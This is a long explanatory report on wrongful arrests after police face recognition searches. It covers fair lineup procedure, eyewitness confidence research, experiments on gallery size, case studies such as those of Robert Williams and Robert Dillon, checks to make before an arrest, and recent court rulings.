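Police already had a lead that had not come from the face search. On February 2, officers had arrested a man who was driving the stolen car. When police showed him a picture of the woman, he called her "Trinidad", the name the victim also gave, and said she was a Facebook friend. After the lineup, Oliver read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the footage.

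### What a fair lineup requires

A lineup tests whether a witness's memory singles out the suspect from other people who fit the same general description. The result means little if anything other than memory singles the suspect out. In 2020, six psychologists led by Gary Wells published nine recommendations for running lineups, and most of the steps below come from those recommendations.

Before showing a suspect to a witness, police need evidence that this person may have committed the crime. Otherwise they will often show witnesses an innocent suspect. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of the suspects in a set of real Houston lineups were innocent. When a lineup follows a face search, Indiana law now requires police to have other evidence first.

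The officer who shows the pictures should not know which one is the suspect. In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator?* describes research in which officers who knew gave witnesses cues, sometimes unconsciously. These cues can increase mistaken picks without the witness noticing the influence. In Woodruff's case, the officer who had requested the search was present and spoke to the victim about the picture he chose. A small department with nobody else available can put each picture in an identical folder and shuffle the folders, so the officer cannot see which picture the witness is viewing.

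The lineup should contain one suspect and at least five fillers who fit the witness's description. Good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing some of the mistaken picks, as *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains. Colloff, Wade and Strange describe a lineup without such fillers in *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*. A woman described her attacker in 1986 as having a full beard, and police showed her Leonard Callace, who had one, with five men who had only moustaches. Callace served six years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

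Before the witness looks at any pictures, the officer should explain that the culprit may not be among them and that the investigation will continue whatever the witness decides. The instructions in Woodruff's case also told the victim that someone he wrongly picked would not face charges or police action just because he had picked them. This assurance makes a guess seem harmless, and it proved wrong, since Oliver requested the warrant largely because of the victim's pick.

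If the witness picks someone, the officer should immediately ask how certain they are and record the answer in the witness's own words, because praise, a frown or news of an arrest can later change the witness's confidence. "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute because it invites a yes, both from a witness who is certain and from one who thinks the face is probably right.

Police should also record the whole procedure on video. The record of Oliver's question is her own testimony, given more than a year later. A video would have shown the victim's first reaction, how long he took and what anyone said before he chose.

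A witness should view a particular suspect only once. After one viewing, the suspect's face is familiar, and the witness may later mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. This is another reason for police to wait for evidence before holding a lineup, because a lineup based on a weak lead may use up the only uncontaminated test of the witness's memory.

Researchers still disagree about whether to show a witness the pictures together or one at a time. The ACLU cites a 2001 review in favor of showing them one at a time, which Detroit now requires. Wixted and Mickes found that witnesses distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better when they saw the pictures together, both in Houston and in a large experiment. In a National Institute of Justice survey, 61% of US agencies showed pictures one at a time and 24% showed them together. The International Association of Chiefs of Police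 accepts both methods in its model *Eyewitness Identification policy*. The choice probably matters less than whether the suspect should be in the lineup at all.

### How far to trust a confident witness

Many courts have treated a witness's confidence as almost worthless. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that ignoring it altogether can lead courts to convict innocent suspects and clear guilty ones, because a hesitant first answer is a warning sign that jurors should know about.

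Wixted and Mickes give the strongest evidence for trusting a witness's confidence in a first, fair test. They compared 348 Houston lineups with an experiment in which 6,230 people watched a mock crime at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. In both, about 97% of the suspects whom witnesses picked with high confidence were guilty, assuming that half of all suspects were guilty. The Houston figure is a model estimate, because nobody knows for certain which of those suspects were guilty.

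The main dispute is over poor viewing conditions. Accuracy among confident witnesses fell to 89% at 210 feet, and to 63% at 20 meters in another experiment, by Lockamyeir and colleagues. Wixted and Mickes reply that people with a poor view are seldom confident. Only 19 of the 1,194 people tested at 20 meters confidently picked a suspect, which also makes the 63% figure uncertain. This reply is less helpful to a detective whose witness had a poor view and is confident anyway, because that witness may well be one of the few who are wrong.

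Confidence also seems useful for judging accuracy in real showups, where police show a witness a single person. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* compared witnesses' confidence with the other evidence in police files. More confident witnesses had usually identified people against whom police had stronger evidence, but the most confident witnesses were no more accurate than moderately confident ones.

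The 97% figure does not apply to a lineup whose suspect came from a face search, because it was calculated on the assumption that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. The experiment had no particular innocent suspect, so the researchers counted one-sixth of the mistaken picks in lineups without the culprit as picks of an innocent suspect. If the suspect stands out, the true share is higher. Colloff and colleagues found that making a suspect stand out reduced accuracy at every level of confidence.

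### Why a face search makes the lineup unfair

A detective usually chooses lineup fillers who fit a description, such as "a heavyset man in his thirties", but a face search selects a suspect whose face closely resembles the culprit's. If the suspect is innocent, the witness sees one person who looks like the culprit and five who only fit the description.

Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist and expert witness in Robert Williams's lawsuit, explained that software had selected Williams's photograph from millions, while a detective had taken the fillers from a collection of saved pictures. She thought it highly probable that Williams looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did.

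The usual fairness check can miss this problem. Researchers give the witness's description to people who never saw the culprit and ask them to guess which person in the lineup is the suspect. If they guess no better than chance, the lineup passes. But Williams and five other heavyset men could all fit the description equally well even if only Williams had the thief's eyes and jaw, and a witness can remember those features without having described them.

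One possible solution is to choose closer look-alikes as fillers. The obvious source is the rest of the candidate list, but police would first have to rule those people out, since one of them could be the culprit. Detroit's current policy forbids fillers who are look-alikes or who come from face recognition. The ACLU cites this rule as a sign that the department recognizes the problem, but the rule also prevents detectives from finding fillers as similar to the culprit as the suspect is. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* explores using generative AI to make the fillers. An invented face cannot belong to the culprit, but six very similar faces would make it harder for a witness to recognize the culprit if he or she is in the lineup.

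### How gallery size affected witnesses

In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants picked an innocent look-alike more often when he came from the largest gallery. The researchers used real booking photographs of Black men, the largest group in their collection, so they could vary the gallery's size without changing its demographic makeup. For each of eight target men, they searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs and took the most similar picture of somebody else from each.

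The 104 participants were students at the University of Notre Dame. Before each lineup, a participant studied one photograph of the target, then sorted eight more into pictures of him and pictures of others, and could not continue until all eight were sorted correctly. After a one-minute break, the participant viewed the lineup, with instructions adapted from those used in Portland, Oregon. The five fillers for each target stayed the same, whoever appeared in the suspect's place.

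The results cover 622 lineups. The number in each row below follows from the published percentages.

| Person in the suspect's place | Lineups | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target himself | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 photographs | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 photographs | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
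| Look-alike from about 24,000 photographs | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The largest gallery may have produced different results because its look-alikes resembled the target more closely. As the galleries grew, the look-alikes' average similarity to the target, as scored by the software, rose from 0.181 to 0.249 to 0.406, while their similarity to the fillers hardly changed. With the largest gallery, participants picked somebody in 62.5% of lineups, not significantly less often than when the target was present.

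In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as the average filler. They picked the innocent look-alike 1.3 times as often with the smallest gallery (8.2% against 6.4% for each filler) and 2.4 times as often with the largest (20.2% against 8.5%). The researchers had chosen better fillers than many detectives could, because they used software to find men who looked fairly similar to the target. Fillers chosen by hand from a small collection might attract even fewer of the mistaken picks.

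The findings on confidence are weaker. Participants who picked someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 when the target was present. When he was absent, it was 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Argueta and colleagues conclude that a larger gallery made people more confident in their mistakes. But the average for the largest gallery differed significantly only from that for the middle one. The averages also include people who picked fillers, so they do not show how confident people were when they picked the look-alike. People were still more confident on average when the target was present, so their confidence was still somewhat useful.

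Leaving out lineups in which participants changed their minds made little difference. The share of participants who picked the look-alike still rose from 6.7% with the smallest gallery to 18.3% with the largest.

The experiment differs from a police lineup in several ways. Participants learned each face from photographs, without stress or a weapon, and saw the lineup minutes later. A real witness may have a weaker memory and may wait days to see a lineup. The 54.9% success rate is still close to that of another study. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed crime videos to 1,584 people, who picked the culprit 59.0% of the time when he or she was in the lineup. The effect of gallery size may differ for women, for other racial groups, or with more than eight targets. The look-alike was always the software's first choice, and no human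 reviewed it. A reviewer would reject some poor matches, but the remaining candidates would look even more like the culprit.

### What a pick is worth

These results can be used to estimate how much a pick should change a detective's mind:

odds after the pick = odds before × (rate of picking the culprit ÷ rate of picking the look-alike)

The ratio is 54.9 ÷ 8.2, or about 6.7, for the smallest gallery and 54.9 ÷ 20.2, or about 2.7, for the largest. Suppose the other evidence gives a 20% chance that the suspect is the culprit, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With the largest gallery, a pick raises the odds to 0.25 × 2.7, or about 0.68. That is a probability of 0.68 ÷ 1.68, or about 40%.

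| Chance that the suspect is the culprit before the lineup | After a pick, gallery of 500 | After a pick, gallery of about 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 35% | 78% | 59% |
| 20% | 63% | 40% |
| 13% | 50% | 29% |

The 35% row uses Wixted and Mickes's estimate of the share of Houston suspects who were guilty. The 13% row continues the earlier illustration, in which a reviewer approves candidates from searches that seldom include the culprit. In that row, 71% of the suspects whom the software, the reviewer and the witness all chose are innocent if the lineup performs as it did with the largest gallery.

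The ratio of 2.7 is rough because it rests on 21 mistaken picks in 104 lineups, and a few different answers would change it. Argueta and colleagues ran the study in two phases. Only participants in the first phase saw lineups with the target, and only those in the second saw look-alikes from the largest gallery. The phases shared four of their six targets, so some of the difference could come from the participants or the faces. But the ratio could be lower still with the much larger galleries that police search.

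When a witness does not pick the suspect, that is also evidence. With the largest gallery, participants did not pick the person in the suspect's place in 45% of lineups when he was the target and 80% when he was not. At those rates, a 50% chance of guilt before the lineup should fall to about 36% if the witness does not pick the suspect. Detectives should record this result, and prosecutors should disclose it, instead of treating it as a failed attempt.

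### Witnesses who have already seen a face online

After a widely reported crime, a witness may see a suspect's picture on social media before police arrange a lineup. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this on 285 people who watched a video of a man stealing a handbag in a bar. Some then browsed a mock social media page for people attending the event, which included either the thief or a look-alike. Others did not see the page. A week later, everyone viewed a lineup.

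When the thief was in the lineup, 45% of people who had not seen the page picked him, compared with only 11% of those who had seen the look-alike. Seeing the thief's own profile did not help, since 45% of that group picked him too. A search by a witness therefore did serious harm and had no measurable benefit.

The result for an innocent look-alike is less clear. When the look-alike replaced the thief in the lineup, 10 of the 42 people who had seen him online picked him, compared with 4 of the 44 who had not seen the page (calculated from the published percentages). This is the expected danger, but the numbers are small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experiment also used only one thief and one look-alike.

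Elphick and colleagues cite an older field study in which witnesses at a lineup picked out 84% of the suspects they had earlier identified in the street. Many of these suspects were probably guilty, but psychologists have found that witnesses tend to stick to an earlier choice, right or wrong. A witness may also remember a face from a screen and believe the memory comes from the crime.

Familiarity is especially misleading in a lineup because usually only the suspect's picture has circulated. If detectives had put Mustapha Kharbouch in a lineup after the Brown shooting, a witness who used X might have recognized him from posts accusing him. Better fillers could not have prevented this unless their pictures had circulated as widely.

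Elphick and colleagues used genuine photographs, so their results do not show how an AI-altered one would affect a witness. Research on police composites is the nearest comparison. Elphick and colleagues report that making a composite does not seem to harm a witness's later accuracy on average, but seeing one that someone else made may harm it if the composite shares a misleading feature with the suspect. An AI-unmasked portrait carries the same risk, since a witness who studies it may remember the invented chin and then pick an innocent person who has a similar one.

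At the first interview, police should ask witnesses not to look for the culprit online, because a witness who has avoided the coverage will give better evidence. Before a lineup, they should ask what pictures, names or posts the witness has seen, and save copies. Detectives should not show the witness the surveillance still, because the witness may compare the lineup with the still instead of with their memory. If the witness has already seen the suspect's face online, using a different photograph in the lineup helps only a little.

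Courts have differed in how they treat identifications made after a witness searched Facebook. In two British cases that Elphick and colleagues describe, convictions stood although witnesses had found suspects on Facebook before the formal lineup. In 2015, an Australian court refused to admit an identification that followed a Facebook search.

### Staff who recognize the search photograph

Detectives sometimes show a candidate's photograph to a shop's employees and record a yes as an identification. The value of that answer depends on what the employee saw and whether they know the person.

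An eyewitness compares a face with a memory, as *Science, evidence, law, and justice* points out. A security worker who has only watched the footage, like the woman who viewed Robert Williams's lineup, has no memory of seeing the culprit in person. Such a worker is comparing two images of a stranger, as the reviewer already did, and probably with less training and a poorer view. The case file should call this an opinion about the footage and should never call the worker an eyewitness.

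A cashier who served the culprit is an eyewitness and should see a properly run lineup, if police have enough evidence besides the face recognition match to hold one. If a detective first shows the cashier a single photograph and asks "Is this him?", any later lineup will test the cashier's memory of that photograph as well as of the theft.

An employee who knows a regular customer well may recognize him even in poor footage. Detectives should show that employee the footage, without a name or the candidate's photograph, and ask whether they know the person. If the employee names the candidate, detectives have useful evidence of who is in the footage. If they show the candidate's photograph instead, the employee may truthfully say, "Yes, I know him, he comes in every week," which only shows that the candidate shops there.

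## Checking the facts before an arrest

By the time a detective considers an arrest, the software, a reviewer and a witness may all have identified the same person from the same facial resemblance. Police can often easily check whether that person was in the right city on the day of the crime, and this check doesn't depend on the person's face. In the known wrongful arrests, police usually had easy access to a fact that suggested someone else was responsible.

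### The known cases

The ACLU keeps the most detailed public list of people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search. Its staff members Yu and Wessler counted 14 in April 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raised the count to 15 in June, after reporters revealed what had happened to Jalil Richardson. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad check in Kentucky. He was not on the April list, and adding him brings the total to at least 16.

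Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) put the number at nine or more in March 2026, while News4JAX (2026) reported more than two dozen in June. All these figures come from advocates, researchers and reporters, not from an official register.

The table covers six of the cases. Many of its details come from lawsuits or from the ACLU, which represented Robert Williams and represents Robert Dillon. An asterisk marks an allegation, and a dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

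| Person, and where police sought the arrest | Image used and witness step | Contrary facts available | Time in custody | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Dark still from store video; a contractor who had only watched the video picked him | Driving home from work during the theft*; no link to a license plate from related thefts* | About 30 hours | Prosecutors dropped the charge; Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 |
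| Randal Reid, Louisiana, 2022 | Photo lineup or other comparison by eye* | Had never been to Louisiana* | — | He sued |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Photo lineup or other comparison by eye* | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | — | — |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville, Florida | Photo lineup* | Lived in Charlotte, North Carolina | Nearly three months | Prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026 |
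| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | Phone picture of a screen*; a restaurant manager picked him | Lived 300 miles away; plate cameras had not recorded his vehicles*; facial scar* | Overnight | Prosecutors dropped the charges; he is suing |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Photo lineup or other comparison by eye* | Records cleared her | About six months | Case dismissed; she is suing for $10 million |

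Yu and Wessler also list Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested in September 2023, but they give only the place and date.

Lipps and Richardson lost more than their time in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. Records cleared her of the bank theft, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. CaraComp's headline says she was jailed for four months, not six, but 3DTested reports that the case ended on Christmas Eve, which fits six months better. She had no coat and no money to get home, and she later lost her house, her car and her dog. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). Richardson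 lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

### Robert Williams: ninth on one list

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent three frames of the store's video to the Michigan State Police for a face search. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023) reviewed the search on behalf of Williams's lawyers and estimated that the chosen frame had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. A baseball cap shaded the face, and the analyst recorded that she could not properly see the hairline, ears, eyebrows or jawline, among other features.

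Two programs each searched about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other, so the program that listed him scored eight other faces as more like the thief's. The analyst also tried an FBI system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none. Anyone who counted Williams's place on the first list as evidence against him should also have counted the other two results as evidence in his favor.

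A supervisor approved the analyst's choice within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause. It omitted the similarity score and the other candidates, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's lawsuit. The next two paragraphs also rely on that complaint, so they give his lawyers' version.

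A salesperson had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds in good light. The detective, Donald Bussa, tried and failed to get store employees to view a lineup. He instead asked the loss-prevention contractor who had watched the video. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She then compared the six photographs in the lineup with a still she had brought, while Bussa stood a few feet away.

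Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had picked Williams, but he omitted that she had never seen the thief in person. He also omitted a license plate that police had from thefts at other stores, which he believed the same man had committed. The plate had no connection to Williams. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience.

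Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, 15 months after the theft, in front of his wife and daughters. "They never asked him if he had an alibi," one of his lawyers told NPR, in a story carried by WGCU (2020). Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video. The prosecutor's office later apologized and, as PBS reported, said the police investigation had not justified the charge. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay Williams $300,000, according to Gander Newsroom (2024).

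### Robert Dillon: a regular customer from 300 miles away

The fullest account of Dillon's case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July. No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

Late on November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on the restaurant's computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these photos rather than a frame exported from the video. Photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail, and the man's face was already turned aside and partly in shadow.

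On December 15, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed the result to the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The figure was a similarity score, not a probability. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

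O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He also agreed to let the local police visit him at home. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. A denial is weak evidence, because a guilty man would probably deny it too, but O'Connell could have checked the scar against the footage.

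In January, an analyst searched the county's license-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles and found neither on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was only moderate evidence in his favor, because cameras miss cars and he could have traveled another way. If the cameras had a 60% chance of recording one of his vehicles during a visit, finding nothing would multiply the odds that he was there by 0.4, lowering a 50% chance to about 29%.

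The restaurant's manager had already given O'Connell a much better reason to doubt the match by saying that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. Dillon would have had to drive five hours to reach the fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, so if the man was a regular, he was almost certainly not Dillon. Yet when an officer showed the manager six photographs, she picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Police never showed any photographs to the girl, according to CBS News's report on the lawsuit.

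Nobody worked on the case for the next six months. On July 31, 2024, O'Connell applied for a warrant, citing the "93% match" and the manager's pick. He wrote that she had chosen the same man face recognition had identified, which made one resemblance look like two pieces of evidence. He left out the plate search, the phone call, Dillon's home 300 miles away and the manager's remark about a regular customer. He also omitted the poor quality of the image and his department's own rule that search results are "strictly investigative leads". A judge signed the warrant the next day.

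A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August, and Dillon had to pledge the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

Further checks might also have found the right man. He collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he had ordered by phone or online, in which case McDonald's could have had a record of his name or payment card. Footage of his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. The lawyers say O'Connell didn't look for the order records or the earlier footage.

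Jacksonville Beach police would say only that the state attorney's office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. But that office and the judge could consider only the information O'Connell gave them.

### Resemblance confirmed by resemblance

In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup after the software had flagged that person. In others, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared two pictures.

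Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a name can pass from one agency to another without the warning that it came from face recognition. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent a still to a national email list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition. Police in the other two heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case.

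Detectives compared the pictures and thought the two women looked similar. Williams, who spent six months in jail, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Location tags on her social media posts could have supported her alibi. The detectives also had another name to investigate, which the thief had put on a fraudulent check.

In several other cases, there was physical evidence against the match. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In the New Jersey case that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest and ten days in jail, the suspect had left behind a shoe, fingerprints on a glass door, DNA on a water bottle and a receipt in his rental car, according to Reisman, a lawyer with the ACLU of New Jersey. Yu and Wessler report that police did not wait for the fingerprint and DNA results,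 which would have pointed to someone else.

*The Washington Post* found the same failure in a January 2025 investigation of eight wrongful arrests. According to the OECD's summary, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), police relied on the software without checking alibis or other evidence.

Haste explains few of these mistakes. Police had almost ten months between the McDonald's incident and Dillon's arrest, and about a year and a half in Kimberlee Williams's case. The ACLU of Maryland reports that in most of the known cases police had also received a notice that a search result is not enough for an arrest. But such a notice does not list the checks a detective must make. Jacksonville Beach's policy required the department to make its "own identity determination", and an officer could easily have thought that a photo lineup satisfied this.

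These cases can make checking look more effective than it is. They became public partly because the people involved could show that they were innocent. Checks might fail to clear an innocent man who lives near the crime scene, has the culprit's build and spent the evening alone, and he might never appear on a list of wrongful identifications.

### The case for the technology

Defenders of face recognition mostly blame the investigators. After the Robert Williams case, the Detroit police told NPR that the software "is used to generate leads only". Cities Today reported that the department blamed the arrest on poor investigative work, which James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The sheriff's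 office had supplied the "93% match" and, according to the ACLU, had wrongly arrested Richardson.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs a face-search system that many Florida agencies share. It said about Dillon's arrest that search results "are never 'matches'" and that the officer had been wrong to base probable cause on a search result.

O'Connell, not the software, left facts out of the warrant application. But the face recognition search made his mistake easier by giving him a man who looked enough like the suspect to convince a witness. A police department that buys the software has to plan for some of its detectives being careless.

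A second argument is that known errors are few compared with the searches police run, with fewer than 20 in more than seven years. British forces, which run thousands of searches a month, had reported no resulting wrongful arrests by November 2025. Many searches also concern serious crimes. According to BridgeDetroit, Detroit police made 115 requests in 2020, including 67 for aggravated assaults, 37 for robberies and three for murders. About 60% produced a possible match. Some of those matches may have led police to violent people they would not otherwise have found, although a possible match does not mean that police solved the crime.

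Defenders of face searches can also point out that witnesses were picking innocent people, such as Leonard Callace, long before police had the software. If police stopped using face searches, they would rely more on tips, sketches and witnesses' memories, which also lead to innocent people. A fair judgment would compare wrongful arrests in cases with a face search to those in similar cases without one, and counts of known errors cannot provide that comparison.

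### Why nobody knows the error rate

The figure both sides need is simple to define:

wrongful arrest rate = wrongful arrests after a face search ÷ all arrests after a face search

The share of arrests following face recognition searches that are wrongful is unknown. Counts of wrongful arrests include only the mistakes that somebody discovered, and police rarely publish the total number of arrests that follow these searches. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches does not give the share, because many searches lead to no arrest.

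Defendants often never learn that police ran a face recognition search. In its brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU quotes a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states. The authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" that they had used the software. Defendants who don't know about the search cannot challenge it or report it as the cause of a wrongful arrest. Some innocent people may also plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and the search would then appear in official records as a success.

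Mistakes often take a long time to become public, if they ever do. Dillon's complaint gives the month of the arrest and the month it became public for 12 of the cases, and in half of them the gap was 11 months or more. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. Any current count therefore probably misses most of the past year's mistakes.

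Some arrests cannot be classified as wrongful or not. Police in Jacksonville arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine in 2015, after a face recognition search in which the software gave his photograph a low score. Lynch said the match was false but could not get enough information about the search to test it. He is not on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests, and it is unclear whether he should be.

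The error rate depends on how many arrests followed face searches and what share of the mistakes came to light, and both numbers are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 15 known wrongful arrests. If police made 100,000 arrests after face searches and every mistake came to light, the error rate is 0.015%. If they made 10,000 and only one mistake in ten came to light, it is 1.5%, a hundred times higher. The public evidence does not rule out either rate.

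Figures from individual cities have the same problem. Craig once estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police relied on it alone. His estimate was about search results rather than arrests, so it is little help in working out how many innocent people go to jail. Detroit has had three known wrongful arrests, and its searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). If the city makes fewer mistakes from now on, the drop in searches may be part of the reason, along with better checking.

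The missing data also make it hard to explain why most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Many programs produce more false matches for Black people, but police may also search for Black suspects more often. In Detroit's 2020 requests, all but four of the unidentified people were Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* points out that Dillon is white, so Black people are not the only ones at risk.

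A police department could estimate its own error rate. It would have to log every search, record which ones led to an arrest, and let outside reviewers examine a random sample of those arrests, including cases that ended in guilty pleas.

### Checks to make before an arrest

The steps below start with the checks that usually take the least effort. A detective who finds a serious contradiction should resolve it before going further, however strong the resemblance.

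If someone is in immediate danger, officers may have to arrest a suspect before they finish checking the facts. A supervisor should then list the remaining checks and have detectives complete them within hours. Checking records on the first day could have spared Lipps most of her time in jail.

1. **Location.** Establish where the person was living and working at the time, and look for any link to the scene. Living far away does not prove innocence, because people travel, but the detective then needs evidence of a journey. Compare the answer with everything witnesses said about the culprit. A "regular customer" should live, work or often stay nearby.

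2. **Alibi.** Find out where the person was at the time of the crime. Asking directly is often quickest, unless it could put someone in danger or lead the person to destroy evidence. Confirm the answer with a record, such as a time clock, or a witness who has no reason to lie. Do this early, because shops and employers may delete their footage. Someone who cannot remember an ordinary evening from a year ago has not given evidence of guilt.

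3. **Records.** With the legal authority each one requires, check phone locations, card payments, plate cameras and sales records from the scene. Decide beforehand how likely each record is to show the person if they were there, so that a negative result gets its proper weight. An in-person purchase in another state at the time of the crime is strong evidence of innocence, provided that the person made it. Keep the negative results in the file.

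4. **Physical description.** Compare height, build, tattoos, scars and any visible condition such as pregnancy, using recent full-length pictures or an officer's visit. A doorway or shelf of known size can help in estimating the culprit's height from the footage. Ask whether time could explain any difference. An adult can gain 70 pounds in a year but cannot grow eight inches.

5. **Independent evidence.** Look for corroboration, such as fingerprints, DNA or stolen goods. Wait for laboratory results that are already on the way, and follow up other names in the file. The software's result, the reviewer's approval and the witness's pick do not count here. Without independent evidence, the detective should keep investigating and not ask for a warrant.

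6. **Full disclosure to the judge.** Tell the prosecutor and the judge that the case began with a face search, how good the image was, where the person ranked and what the witness actually saw. Include every fact that points away from the person. A supervisor with investigative experience should compare the application with the whole file before it goes out. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams now requires its face recognition examiners to disclose such information, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

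On the facts alleged in Dillon's lawsuit, an honest application might have read:

> A face search returned Mr. Dillon as a lead. The image used was a photograph of a computer screen, and the man's face was partly in shadow. We do not know how many other candidates the search returned. The restaurant's manager later picked Mr. Dillon from six photographs. She was busy during the incident and did not hear everything the man said to the girl. She described him as a regular customer, but Mr. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he has never visited the city. He reports a scar from his hairline to his nose, which we have not compared with the footage. Plate cameras in the county did not record either of his vehicles from November 1 to 3. We have not shown the girl any photographs. We have no other evidence that he was there.

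## Court rulings, laws and police policy

American police policies have long stated that a face search result is not probable cause, according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) in an Ohio murder case. Detectives who had received that warning still arrested innocent people. Some courts and legislatures now go further, with rules about what judges and defendants must be told and what a lineup requires.

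### Osorio: a match with nothing behind it

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit over his 2024 arrest for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. ID Tech, citing Reuters, reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

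The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law, and argued that Osorio had not shown one. Meredith refused to grant him immunity at this stage and found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. The ruling covers both the lack of investigation and the incomplete warrant application. Kilmer can still contest the facts, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's account is true.

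Other judges do not have to follow the ruling because it is from a trial court, and the judge issued it about two years after Osorio went to jail. A detective could also try to use a photo lineup as the missing corroboration, and Porcha Woodruff's case shows that this can work well in court.

### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the Detroit officer who requested the warrant for her arrest. Michigan Public reports that Levy called her arrest and hours in jail "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

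Woodruff's case differs from Osorio's mainly because the carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from six photographs. American courts usually accept a victim's identification as probable cause unless the police have a reason to doubt it. The ACLU quotes Levy's ruling as finding that face recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the technology and human error, but the victim's identification gave the officer a separate ground for the arrest.

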